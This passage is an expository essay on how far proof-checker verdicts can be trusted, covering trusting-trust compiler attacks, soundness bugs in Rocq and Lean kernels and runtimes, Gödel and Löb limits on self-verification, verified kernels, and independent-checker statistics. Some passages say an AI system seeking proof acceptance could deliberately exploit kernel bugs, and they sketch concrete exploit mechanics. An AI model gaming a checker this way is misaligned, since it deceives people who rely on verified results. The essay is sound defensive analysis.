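Henry Spencer suggested a way to detect this attack in a short online post in 1998. David A. Wheeler developed the idea, named it *diverse double-compiling*, and proved that it works under certain assumptions. Let A be the suspect compiler's executable and s its published source. The tester also needs a second compiler, T, that can compile s. In the simplest case, the developers say that they built A by compiling s with a compiler that itself came from s. The test then goes as follows:

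1. Compile s with T to produce a new compiler, B.
2. Compile s with B to produce another compiler, C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If nothing has been tampered with, A and B will be different files, because T and A came from different developers and translate the same source into different machine instructions. But A and B are both translations of s, so they should produce the same output when given the same input. Compiling s with A produces another copy of A, so C, the result of compiling s with B, should be identical to A.

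If A is corrupted, it contains hidden code that does not appear in s. Compiling s with A reproduces the hidden code, so an ordinary rebuild does not expose it. But the tester never used A to make B or C, so C lacks the hidden code and the comparison shows a difference. If the developers built A with an older version of the compiler, the tester uses that version's source in the first step.

T can be slow and may contain malicious code, as long as none of that code affects this test. The tester also has to trust the computers that run the test and the program that compares the files. The compiler described by s must be deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input. If it stamps the date into its output, for example, C and A may differ even though A corresponds to s. A match shows only that A corresponds to s, so someone still has to read s to check it for malicious code.

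In Wheeler's trials, the method exposed a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler and also worked on GCC, a large, widely used compiler. The tester still has to trust something, but the method makes an attacker's job much harder. To escape detection, the attacker has to corrupt T or the testing process as well as A, and the tester can repeat the test with other compilers, or with one nobody else has seen.

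### Building a compiler from a tiny seed

Another defence is to avoid inheriting a large executable. Most compilers are written in the language they compile, so building one from source requires an earlier executable of a similar compiler. The essay *Finding the Bottom Turtle* traces a path back from the current version of GCC. Building that version requires GCC 4.7, the last one written entirely in C. GCC 4.7 in turn requires GCC 2.95, which requires a much smaller compiler called tcc. Programmers can build tcc with GNU Mes, which combines a C compiler written in Scheme with a Scheme interpreter written in a simple form of C.

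When the essay appeared, starting from Mes had reduced the executables that people had to accept without source code from about 250 megabytes to about 60, still far too much to check by hand. The stage0 project aimed to replace the remaining executables with a program that does little more than read pairs of hexadecimal digits and store them as machine code. Programmers would use it to enter a slightly more capable program, use that to build a simple assembler, and continue in steps until they could build Mes.

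In 2023 the developers of GNU Guix, a Linux distribution, completed a chain of this kind, which starts from a 357-byte program and leads to more than 22,000 software packages. A person can check 357 bytes against the processor's manual. An attacker can therefore no longer hide malicious code in an old compiler executable whose origin nobody can trace. The source code of each later stage might still contain something malicious, and being able to check the first program doesn't mean a person can check all of that code.

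The builders still need a computer that is already running. According to the essay, an ordinary PC runs hundreds of megabytes of firmware before the first instruction the user controls. Some of it can run without the operating system detecting it, and another part runs on a separate processor with access to the whole machine. The essay's hypothetical alternative is to start with a very simple machine whose first program is physical wiring, then use it to build firmware for a better one.

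### Processors and their specifications

Proofs about machine code depend on a specification of what the processor does. In *How can you trust formally verified software?*, a talk about his work at the chip designer Arm, Alastair Reid asks whether that specification is correct and whether the actual processor matches it. Arm checked its specification with both testing and formal verification. Reid said that getting the specification down to zero bugs was a continuing challenge because the processor's design kept changing.

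A specification can also leave out something that matters. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, and a simple model treats those instructions as if they had never run. But they leave traces in the processor's fast memory, and an attacker can recover secret data by measuring how long later operations take. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks, revealed in 2018, exploit this behaviour. Coopersmith (2026), in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, points out that formal proofs gave no protection because processors behaved differently from people's models of them. A theorem that a program computes the right answers could still hold, but a theorem that it keeps data secret would need a better model of the processor.

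### Failures in the kernel and the runtime

In early 2026, people using Anthropic's AI model Claude found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel, the layer that is supposed to catch errors in all the others. The kernel has had particular trouble with its *guard checker*, which makes sure that recursive functions finish. The insertion sort described earlier passes such a check because each call works on a shorter list. A function defined by f(n) = f(n) + 1 must fail, because subtracting f(n) from both sides gives 0 = 1.

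The Rocq Prover's changelog lists fixes for several guard-checker inconsistencies in version 9.1 (September 2025) and another fix to the treatment of nested recursive functions in version 9.2 (March 2026). The security company VulnCheck describes a guard-checker bug, also fixed in 9.2, that let a user prove this kind of contradiction. The false proof needed no extra axioms or unsafe settings, and Rocq's Print Assumptions command, which lists the assumptions a proof relies on, listed none for it.

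Another advisory, VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Guard Checker Trusts Corrupted Recursive Tree After Transport*, followed in August 2026. A user could hide a non-terminating function by converting data between two provably equal types. The demonstration added two axioms, but they were consistent with Rocq's logic, so the guard checker was again at fault. The developers had proposed a fix but not yet merged it.

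The Print Assumptions command can itself fail. VulnCheck describes a way to switch off one of the kernel's consistency checks in part of a project without the command reporting it. The kernel followed its settings, but the command misreported those settings to the user. The standalone checker coqchk rejects the resulting file.

The false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that appeared in Lean in September 2026 relied on a bug in a different layer. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2, and its known proofs are extremely long. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, presented a false proof that fits in a screenshot, with the blue check marks that Lean displays beside a proven theorem. Ilunga's team at the security firm Trail of Bits had found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

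Lean can evaluate an expression by following the logical definitions or by running compiled machine code, which is faster. The two methods gave different results for a function that extracts part of a text. When the function was asked for one byte at an extremely high position, the logical definition correctly gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original text, "a truly marvelous proof". The team used one method to prove that the result was empty and the other to prove that it was the original text. Together, the two proofs imply that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction the team could derive Fermat's Last Theorem, or its negation.

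The failure here was in Lean's runtime, the compiled code that supports Lean programs, not in the kernel. When a proof accepts an answer from compiled code, Lean adds an axiom stating that the answer is right, and Lean's command for listing axioms displayed it. According to Lean's reference manual, ordinary proofs should depend on no axioms except three standard ones, so the extra axiom was a warning. A user who looked only at the blue check marks would have missed it. Outside checkers cannot confirm a proof that relies on compiled code like this, because they do not have Lean's compiler. Lean's developers merged a fix for the most urgent part of the bug about three hours after the report and resolved the rest within five days.

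Another runtime bug affected a program that really was verified. AI agents had written lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib, and proved that decompressing compressed data gives back the original for any input under a gigabyte. In April 2026, the experiment in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* used Claude to test the program more than 105 million times. Claude found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found a bug in how the runtime calculated the memory an array needs, which was by adding 24 to the array's length in bytes. For the greatest possible length, 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps around to 23, much as in the faulty binary search, so the runtime would reserve 23 bytes and then let the program write far more. The tests also crashed the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which nobody had proved anything about.

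### What the user still assumes

A theorem about a program and the program's behaviour on a real machine depend on different layers. *Trust* distinguishes these layers using a list that Carneiro compiled for Lean, and a similar division applies to other proof assistants.

| Layer | What the user assumes | Needed for the theorem? | Needed for the running program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | The formal statement and its definitions mean what the user thinks they mean | Yes | Yes |
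| Logic | The axioms and rules cannot lead to a contradiction | Yes | Yes |
| Checker | The kernel applies those rules correctly | Yes | Yes |
| Checker's software | The compiler, libraries and operating system run the checker faithfully on the right proof | Yes | Yes |
| Checker's hardware | The processor and firmware do not corrupt the check | Yes | Yes |
| Program's compiler and runtime | The executable does what the verified source says | No | Yes |
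| Program's hardware | The machine that runs the program behaves as the proof's model says | No | Yes |

Better tools can make some of these assumptions safer. A verified kernel reduces the risk in the third row, and a verified compiler reduces it in the sixth. For proofs that might be dishonest, Lean's manual recommends a tool called comparator. The user writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file, and the tool checks that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement. It builds the proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain malicious code, then passes an exported copy to several kernels. The manual warns that the sandbox might be insecure, that one bug might affect every kernel, and that the user might have written the wrong statement.

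Paulson wrote in the mailing-list discussion that he had never seen a piece of work spoilt by a soundness bug in a theorem prover, but had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties. This suggests that the first row has usually mattered more than the third. But his experience was mainly with people who wanted their proofs to be right and had no reason to look for a kernel bug. An AI system trained to get proofs accepted might exploit such a bug if it found one, and Lean's manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberate attempts to deceive.

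## Can a checker prove itself sound?

A kernel is a program, so developers can try to use a proof assistant to prove that it has no soundness bugs. The most convenient one to use is the proof assistant that the kernel belongs to, but a kernel that accepts every proof would also accept an invalid proof of its own soundness.

In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system that can handle basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. This limit applies even to a proof assistant with no bugs, so anyone who verifies a kernel has to assume something that the kernel's own logic cannot prove.

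### Gödel's theorem and Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal system, such as Lean's logic, whose proofs a program can check. We can encode any proof as a number, which turns proof checking into arithmetic. T can therefore express the claim that there is a T-proof of a statement A, which logicians write as □A. Let ⊥ stand for a contradiction such as 0 = 1. T is consistent if it does not prove ⊥, so the claim that T is consistent is ¬□⊥, where ¬ means "not". Gödel's *second incompleteness theorem* states that if T is consistent and includes enough arithmetic, then

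T ⊬ ¬□⊥,

where ⊬ means "does not prove". Gödel constructed a sentence G that T proves to be equivalent to ¬□G, the claim that T does not prove G. The argument then has three steps:

1. Suppose T proves G. Checking that proof is a calculation, and T can carry it out, so T also proves □G. But G is equivalent to ¬□G, so T proves a contradiction. If T is consistent, then, it does not prove G.
2. Step 1 uses only elementary reasoning about proofs, which T can reproduce. So T proves that if T is consistent, then ¬□G. Since ¬□G is equivalent to G, T proves that if T is consistent, then G.
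3. If T also proved that T is consistent, it would prove G, and by step 1 it would be inconsistent.

A proof in T that T is consistent would therefore show that T is inconsistent.

Soundness requires more than consistency. If a checker for T is sound, then whenever it accepts a proof of A, A is true. For each statement A, this is the claim □A → A, where the arrow means "if … then". It seems harmless, but Martin Löb proved in 1955 that

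if T ⊢ □A → A, then T ⊢ A,

where ⊢ means "proves". In other words, T can prove that its proofs of A are reliable only if it can already prove A. Suppose somebody proved in Lean that if Lean's logic proves the twin prime conjecture, then the conjecture is true. *Löb's theorem* would turn this into a proof of the conjecture itself.

Gödel's theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where A is ⊥, because □⊥ → ⊥ means the same as ¬□⊥. Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's. Suppose T proves □A → A, and add ¬A to its axioms. The enlarged system proves ¬□A, the claim that T does not prove A. Adding ¬A leads to a contradiction exactly when T proves A, so the enlarged system has in effect proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent, so T proves A.

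### The Löbian obstacle

Löb's theorem also causes trouble for a program that designs its own replacement. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) considers an AI agent that acts only after proving in T that the action serves its goal. Suppose the goal is to keep a reactor below a set temperature, and the agent could hand control to a faster successor that follows the same rule. The agent cannot predict what the successor will do, but it can prove that the successor will act only on proofs in T.

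To approve the successor, the agent has to infer "this action is safe" from "T proves that this action is safe". This is □A → A again, and T proves it only for actions that T can already prove safe. So the agent would have to verify each of the successor's actions individually, which would defeat the purpose of building a successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this problem the *Löbian obstacle*.

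An agent can avoid the obstacle by giving its successor a weaker system. Let T₀ be a basic system, and let each later system Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the claim that Tₙ's proofs are reliable. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈, and so on. The tenth successor uses T₀ and can't approve another in this way.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe several partial solutions. One, which Benja Fallenstein suggested, adds a constant κ for an unspecified number of remaining steps. A proof about κ steps counts as a guarantee for only κ − 1 steps, so each handover uses up one step. Because κ has no fixed value, an agent and its successor can use the same axioms. Another partial solution is an infinite sequence of systems in which each can prove the next one sound.

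Unlimited handovers create a new risk, which Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. An agent that has to press a button at some point may leave it to a successor, and if every successor reasons the same way, the button never gets pressed. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered the underlying problem only partly solved, and left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to modify itself. The obstacle hardly affects today's AI agents directly, because they do not wait for proofs before acting, but it does affect people who want to verify proof checkers.

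### Milawa's chain of checkers

Gödel's theorem allows a system to prove that a simpler checker could justify everything a more complicated checker accepts. The theorem prover Milawa, which has eleven levels of proof checker, relies on this. *A self-verifying theorem prover* reports that Milawa's developer proved the *fidelity* of each level above Level 1, meaning that whenever Level n accepts a proof of A, a Level 1 proof of A exists (□ₙA → □₁A). This does not include the step from □₁A to A, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle.

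Level 1 checks the proof that Level 2 is faithful, Level 2 checks the proof that Level 3 is faithful, and so on up to Level 11. Someone who accepts Level 1 therefore has a reason to accept each later level in turn. But no level can show that Level 1 is sound, so people still have to judge that by reading it or by using a different proof assistant, such as HOL4.

### HOL Light and Candle

A stronger system can also prove that a weaker one is consistent. John Harrison used this in 2006 in the self-verification of HOL Light, which consists of two theorems:

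HOL ⊢ Con(HOL without infinity)

HOL + a larger infinity ⊢ Con(HOL)

One of HOL Light's axioms states that an infinite type exists. Harrison removed this axiom and proved, in ordinary HOL Light, that the remaining logic is consistent. He then proved that the full logic is consistent, but he needed an extra axiom that provides a much larger infinite type. Neither proof establishes the consistency of the full logic using only that logic.

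The proofs are still useful, because most kernel bugs have nothing to do with the size of the infinite types. If Harrison's model of the kernel had contained a substitution mistake, such as the earlier example of failing to rename a variable, both proofs should have failed at that point.

Harrison's proofs left out definitions and the compiler. Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues (2022) closed both gaps with Candle, a verified clone of HOL Light. Candle runs on CakeML, a version of ML with a verified compiler. They proved in HOL4 that every theorem exported by the machine-code program is valid in higher-order logic, the logic of HOL Light. This holds even when users run their own ML code inside Candle, so that code cannot forge theorems. Users still rely on HOL4 and on the accuracy of the processor model used in the proof.

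### A Lean checker that Claude wrote and verified

Lean had no verified kernel in 2026, when AI models began finding bugs in its existing one. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls people worrying that AI agents might exploit such bugs instead of proving what they were asked to. Breitner had not seen an agent do this without being told to, but thought the only real remedy was a checker proven never to accept a false statement.

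Breitner first tried an approach based on certificates, and on 30 July 2026 asked Claude to write a checker that would justify every step in a small system of set theory. When the checker replaced one expression with another, it would prove that both stood for the same set, and when it decided that an expression had a certain type, it would prove that the expression's set was a member of the type's set. The checker handled a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra work made it too slow for practical use. Breitner abandoned the checker but kept a by-product, a tool that constructs every kind of inductive type from five basic ones and proves that the expected rules hold.

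The next attempt replaced the separate justifications with a single proof about the checker. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) introduces *con-leche* as the first Lean kernel that is written in Lean and has a consistency proof. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. When checking Mathlib, con-leche executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel and finishes in about 100 seconds on eight threads. Weeks after its release, mathematicians used it to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

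Con-leche's theorem states that every environment Con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. An environment is the collection of definitions and theorems accepted so far. A model assigns a set to each type and a member of that set to each expression of the type. Con-leche's proof follows a model that Mario Carneiro devised for Lean's logic. Lean treats statements as types, so each statement also gets a set, which has one member if the statement is true and none if it is false. A proof of the statement must correspond to a member of that set.

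The theorem rules out con-leche accepting a proof of a contradiction, because such a proof would have to correspond to a member of the empty set, which has no members. The theorem also rules out bugs like the one behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, where the official kernel failed to check part of a definition. A checker with that bug would accept environments that have no model, so nobody could prove the theorem about it unless the tool checking that proof was also faulty.

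### Which set theory does con-leche rely on?

Lean's logic is stronger than ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. SnO2WMaN (2025), in *FFL Monthly Report 2025/10*, announced a Lean proof that ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, no proof of this exists within ZFC unless ZFC is inconsistent. Lean gets its extra strength from an endless series of *universes*, types whose members are types. Modelling them takes *inaccessible cardinals*, infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller ones by operations such as taking all the subsets of a set. Carneiro had already shown that Lean's logic is consistent if ZFC stays consistent when we add, for every whole number n, the axiom that at least n inaccessible cardinals exist.

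Con-leche's proof assumes that the set theory behind its model is consistent. Even a better proof would need some assumption of this kind. *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, by Bresolin and Mamino, draws on a result by Benjamin Werner that, for any particular n, Lean can construct a model of ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals. But if Lean could prove that the axioms for all n are consistent together, it could combine this with Carneiro's argument to prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it would then be inconsistent.

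A consistent system can still prove false statements. If ZFC is consistent, then so is ZFC with the added axiom "ZFC is inconsistent", but a theorem of that system might well be false. Bresolin and Mamino therefore asked whether a mathematician who accepts the inaccessible cardinals should believe a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture, and proved that they should. Lean's logic proves a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers exactly when the set theory that mathematician accepts does. Bresolin and Mamino have checked in Lean that Lean can prove whatever the set theory proves in this area. The mathematician needs the converse, that the set theory can prove whatever Lean proves in this area, which has only a conventional written proof.

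### From con-leche to con-ron

Con-leche's theorem covers only its source code. A bug in Lean's compiler, runtime or library for large numbers, like the one behind the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, could still make con-leche accept a bad proof.

Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. The translation, con-ron, has its own proof, made with Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean. According to de Moura, the proof shows that con-ron refines con-leche's checking algorithm, which means roughly that con-ron accepts a proof only if con-leche's algorithm would. If a user runs both checkers, compiler or runtime bugs can let a false proof through only if Lean and Rust both have a bug that accepts it. De Moura considers that very unlikely.

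Con-ron does not protect against mistakes in the consistency proof, because it is meant to behave exactly as con-leche does. Aeneas also has to represent the Rust program faithfully in Lean, or the proof will be about a different program.

### The state of lean4lean

Carneiro's project to verify his checker, lean4lean, is older and still unfinished. Con-leche's proof interprets expressions directly as sets, whereas Carneiro first defines Lean's typing rules formally and then proves that the checker follows them. He has done this for the main body of the checker, which consists of four functions that simplify expressions, compare them and work out their types. His paper lists inductive types and the code that adds new declarations as unfinished. Without that code, the kernel can't be used to build up a library.

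Some of the project's most useful results came from proofs that failed. Carneiro found an error in a proof he had written by hand in 2019, which was supposed to show that any two types of the same expression are equal by definition. He still believes the result but now calls it a conjecture. The error does not affect his argument for Lean's consistency, which does not depend on that result.

Another failed proof exposed a soundness bug in Lean. To save time, Lean stored a short summary with each expression, including whether it contained variables. If an expression had 2²⁴ (about 17 million) nested operations, the summary could overflow. Lean then printed an error message but continued as if the expression had no variables, which made it possible to prove that two different universes were equal. The developers fixed the bug after Carneiro reported it. Ordinary tests would probably never have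 included such an expression.

Gödel's theorem limits this project too. Carneiro thinks it unlikely that anyone can prove in Lean that a Lean checker always finishes, because such proofs generally require assumptions about as strong as those needed to prove Lean consistent. In fact, Lean's rules allow some calculations that never end. Lean4lean therefore stops after 1,000 nested calls between its main functions, a limit that checking Mathlib never reaches. Stopping early can make it reject a correct proof, but not accept an incorrect one.

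In July 2026, lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types was ported from the official code. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) argues that completing lean4lean's verification would have exposed the bug. In October, de Moura expected the verification to take a few more months. By December, there were rumours that AI had completed the theory behind lean4lean, but Breitner noted that it was still unpublished. A complete proof would be valuable even with con-leche available, because lean4lean follows the official kernel so closely that the two are likely to share flaws.

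### Is this a vicious circle?

People use con-leche because they worry about bugs in Lean's official kernel, but that same kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. If it wrongly accepted that proof, con-leche might be unsound as well. The argument is therefore partly circular, but it greatly reduces what users have to assume. With con-leche, they can assume only that the official kernel was right about this one proof, rather than about every proof it will ever receive, including proofs designed to exploit its bugs.

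That proof is public and changes only when con-leche does, so people can recheck it with other kernels, or with the official kernel after each bug fix. It is also unlikely to have exploited a bug by accident. For example, the bug behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture didn't affect proofs written in the normal way. According to de Moura, triggering it required bypassing Lean's usual front end and sending a malformed definition straight to the kernel. But an AI system could do this deliberately to get its proof accepted, and an AI system wrote con-leche's proof, so there is good reason to recheck it with another kernel or a fixed version of the official one.

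If this one proof is valid, con-leche's theorem rules out contradictions in the logic con-leche implements and programming mistakes in its checking algorithm, such as skipped checks and faulty substitutions. It does not rule out a hardware fault or a contradiction in the underlying set theory. The theorem also depends on the formal definition of a model being right, which people have to judge by reading it. It cannot help a user who has formalised the wrong statement.

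Moving the consistency proof to a different proof assistant would avoid the circularity of relying on Lean's kernel. Bresolin and Mamino suggest formalising Carneiro's model in Isabelle/ZF, a version of Isabelle based on set theory, which would yield a Lean kernel verified in Isabelle. It might also allow a program to translate Lean proofs about whole numbers into set-theoretic proofs that Isabelle could check. Bresolin and Mamino do not yet know whether such a translator would be practical.

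## How much do additional independent checkers add?

Proving a checker sound takes a lot of work. An easier precaution is to use a second checker, written by different people, and accept a result only if both approve it. The benefit depends on how often the second checker misses errors that the first one also missed.

### Independent and shared misses

Suppose each checker misses a fraction q of all errors. The misses are *independent* if knowing that one checker has missed an error tells us nothing about whether another will. In that case, n checkers together miss only

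qⁿ

of the errors. Two checkers that each miss 1% would jointly miss 0.01%, and a third would reduce this to one error in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each checker's misses are shared, perhaps because both developers misread the same paragraph of a manual. An error that several checkers miss for the same reason is a *common-cause failure*. These shared misses amount to 0.1% of all errors. Each checker also misses another 0.9% independently, and both miss the same one by coincidence in about 0.9% × 0.9%, or 0.008%, of cases. Together they miss about 0.11%, eleven times as much as if they were independent. If c is the shared fraction of each checker's misses, n checkers together miss about

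cq + ((1 − c)q)ⁿ.

More checkers shrink the second term but not the first, so the total never falls below cq.

Checkers can also miss the same errors simply because some errors are harder to spot. Eckhardt and Lee analysed this effect in 1985. Suppose that every checker always catches the same 90% of errors and has a one in ten chance of missing each of the others. Each checker misses 1% of errors overall, but two checkers both miss 0.1%, ten times the 0.01% expected if their misses were independent. In general, if θ is the chance of missing a particular error and q is its average over all errors, two checkers jointly miss the average of θ², which equals q² plus the variance of θ. In this model, their misses are independent only if all errors are equally hard to catch.

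| Checkers | Missed if independent | Missed if a tenth of misses are shared by all | Missed if a tenth of errors are hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.1081% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1001% | 0.01% |

A second checker helps a great deal in every column, but a third is almost useless if it shares the others' blind spot.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In *N-version programming*, several teams separately write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. By the 1980s, engineers were using two-version systems on the Airbus A310 and on Swedish railways. If the A310's two versions kept disagreeing, the system disconnected the flap controls and backup procedures took over. On the railways, a disagreement turned the signals red. Some researchers expected voting to make software extremely reliable because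 they assumed that separately written programs fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The specification had been used in an earlier experiment, which had exposed its ambiguities. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have filtered out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on one million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already undergone several million tests.

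Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, only about 127 tests would have had more than one failure. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

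About half of the faults affected more than one program. For instance, the programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot about 180. This made one program fail 37 times and another 231 times, including on every test that the first one failed. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer after rounding. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame for either mistake. The programmers had independently found the same parts of the problem difficult.

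Majority voting still reduced failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that the average program failed on about 700 tests in a million, while a majority vote among three programs failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about 1.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at UCLA and a leading advocate of N-version programming, objected that Knight and Leveson had measured only the quality of their "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". Avizienis and three former students argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Their own experiment used six programs in six languages. They removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair of these was identical.

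Knight and Leveson replied that the study should not have counted identical faults, because different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of two programs, can make both fail on the same input. The UCLA study had not reported how often its programs failed together. They also pointed out that the study's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers little room for different designs.

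*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* reports a NASA experiment that provided better evidence. Its 20 programs were written at four universities, using a development process close to UCLA's. According to Knight and Leveson, the results were also inconsistent with independent failures, and one of their critics, John Kelly, was on the team. The critics were right that the original experiment was small, with programs of at most about a thousand lines, but they had no data showing that a better process makes failures independent.

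Knight and Leveson claimed only that N-version programming may be less reliable than calculations based on independence predict, not that it was useless. This possible gap matters most where reliability requirements are highest. American regulators wanted critical aircraft systems to fail no more than about once in a billion hours, and a single computer would have to run for over 100,000 years to reach that total. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at this level, and that other arguments for it are too weak to justify treating it as an axiom.

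The other drawback was cost, since N versions cost about N times as much as one. Regehr pointed out that some tasks already have many independent versions, such as the dozens of C compilers. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions of a program now that language models can write them cheaply, though versions from the same model may share its mistakes.

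### The disproof that passed two checkers

The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026 passed both Lean's official kernel and nanoda, the main outside checker for Lean proofs, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a disproof, produced with AI assistance and with no steps left unproven. It got past Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda because of two unrelated bugs.

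Lean's bug was in how its kernel handled nested inductive types, such as a tree whose nodes hold lists of smaller trees. The kernel replaces "list of trees" with a generated type and checks that instead. But the containing type can have an extra parameter that none of its contents mention. The generated type left out this parameter, so the kernel never checked what the user had supplied for it.

Nanoda did check that parameter, but it had a bug in how it handled *projections*, expressions that extract one component of a structure, such as the first item in a pair. A projection includes the name of the type of structure it applies to, and nanoda didn't check that this name was correct. So it could accept an expression that treated one kind of structure as another, which is like looking up the postcode in a record that contains only temperatures.

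Kumar's file put a faulty projection of this kind in the parameter that Lean's kernel ignored. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, which keeps the exploit as a test for other checkers, describes the projection as only the payload. Other nonsense there would have passed Lean's check but not nanoda's. According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the kernel bug made it possible to exploit unrelated bugs in an outside checker at the same time. An attacker could fill the ignored parameter with whatever the other checker would accept.

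Jeremy Chen reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed about a week before anyone reported the bug in Lean. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the kernel bug. Within an hour, Lean's developers wrote a fix that makes the kernel check the forgotten parameters, and they released it the same day. De Moura recounts that Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner suggested that both bugs surfaced at about the same time because AI models had become able to find them.

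Each checker had its own flaw, so this was not a common-cause failure. The failure of lean4lean did have a common cause, because lean4lean had inherited the kernel's bug along with some of its code. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that it is "not really an independent implementation". De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, but that users need current versions of both checkers. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the disproof.

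### Have second checkers caught anything?

Paulson said on 30 July that he knew of no independent checker that had caught an error a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all of a further batch of mistakes in Lean's kernel. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found the mistakes with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity, and Lean's developers had fixed them in six changes to the code.

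These statements are compatible. Paulson was writing about cases where a second checker reveals a problem by rejecting a bad proof that a kernel accepted. In the audit, the AI system found the mistakes. De Moura's claim is that also running nanoda would have protected users from anyone who tried to exploit them. No proof that people were relying on had to be withdrawn.

Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) classifies three of the six changes as fixes for soundness problems and one as a fix for a possible problem, while the other two fixed no known soundness problem. Only one of the six affected people using comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs that might be dishonest. For them, nanoda protected against one real hole and may also have protected against holes nobody had found yet.

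Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* and *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* each contain a proof of a contradiction. The official kernel still accepted both proofs in version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, but nanoda rejects them.

Paulson's observation is weaker evidence against second checkers than it may seem. A second checker can catch only the errors that the first one misses, and people who want their proofs to be right very rarely trigger a kernel bug, so even a perfect second checker would have had few errors to catch. The bug that coqchk exposed in Coq seems to be one of the rare exceptions.

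### How the Lean Kernel Arena tests checkers

The Lean Kernel Arena is a public website that runs many Lean checkers on the same tests. The tests include valid proofs, invalid proofs, and corner cases where either answer is acceptable. A checker may decline a test that uses features it does not support. The site ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid ones they reject, and then by how quickly they check Mathlib.

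Breitner's *Kernel Arena Update* (2026) listed five checkers in February 2026, three of them complete. By late November there were 36, written in languages including Haskell, COBOL and x86 assembly. Of these, 27 accepted none of the 97 invalid proofs, although some declined to judge a few. The other nine each accepted at least one, and six of them accepted the same one.

Those 36 checkers are far from independent. Two of the six that made the same mistake are the fast and slow variants of one program. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanobruijn"* describes nanobruijn as a modified copy of nanoda, and con-ron is a translation of con-leche. Writing checkers in different programming languages protects against a bug in any one compiler, but not against a shared misunderstanding of Lean's rules.

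A perfect score is also weak evidence of how many new errors a checker would miss. The tests are public, many reproduce exploits that people have already found, and developers can keep fixing a checker until it passes. We therefore cannot estimate q or c in the formulas above from these results. The tests are more useful for preventing old bugs from returning and for finding the same bug in other checkers.

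The site's results also show that requiring every checker to approve can block valid proofs. Lean4lean accepts none of the invalid proofs, but it rejects seven valid ones, including a test based on proofs about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations. If two checkers each wrongly reject 1% of valid proofs independently, about 2% will fail to get both approvals. This is mostly an inconvenience for mathematicians, who can investigate the disagreement, but a flight-control program has less time to resolve one.

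### When someone is looking for errors

The miss rates in the formulas apply to errors that arise by chance. They can be badly misleading when a person or an AI system is searching for a proof that every checker will wrongly accept.

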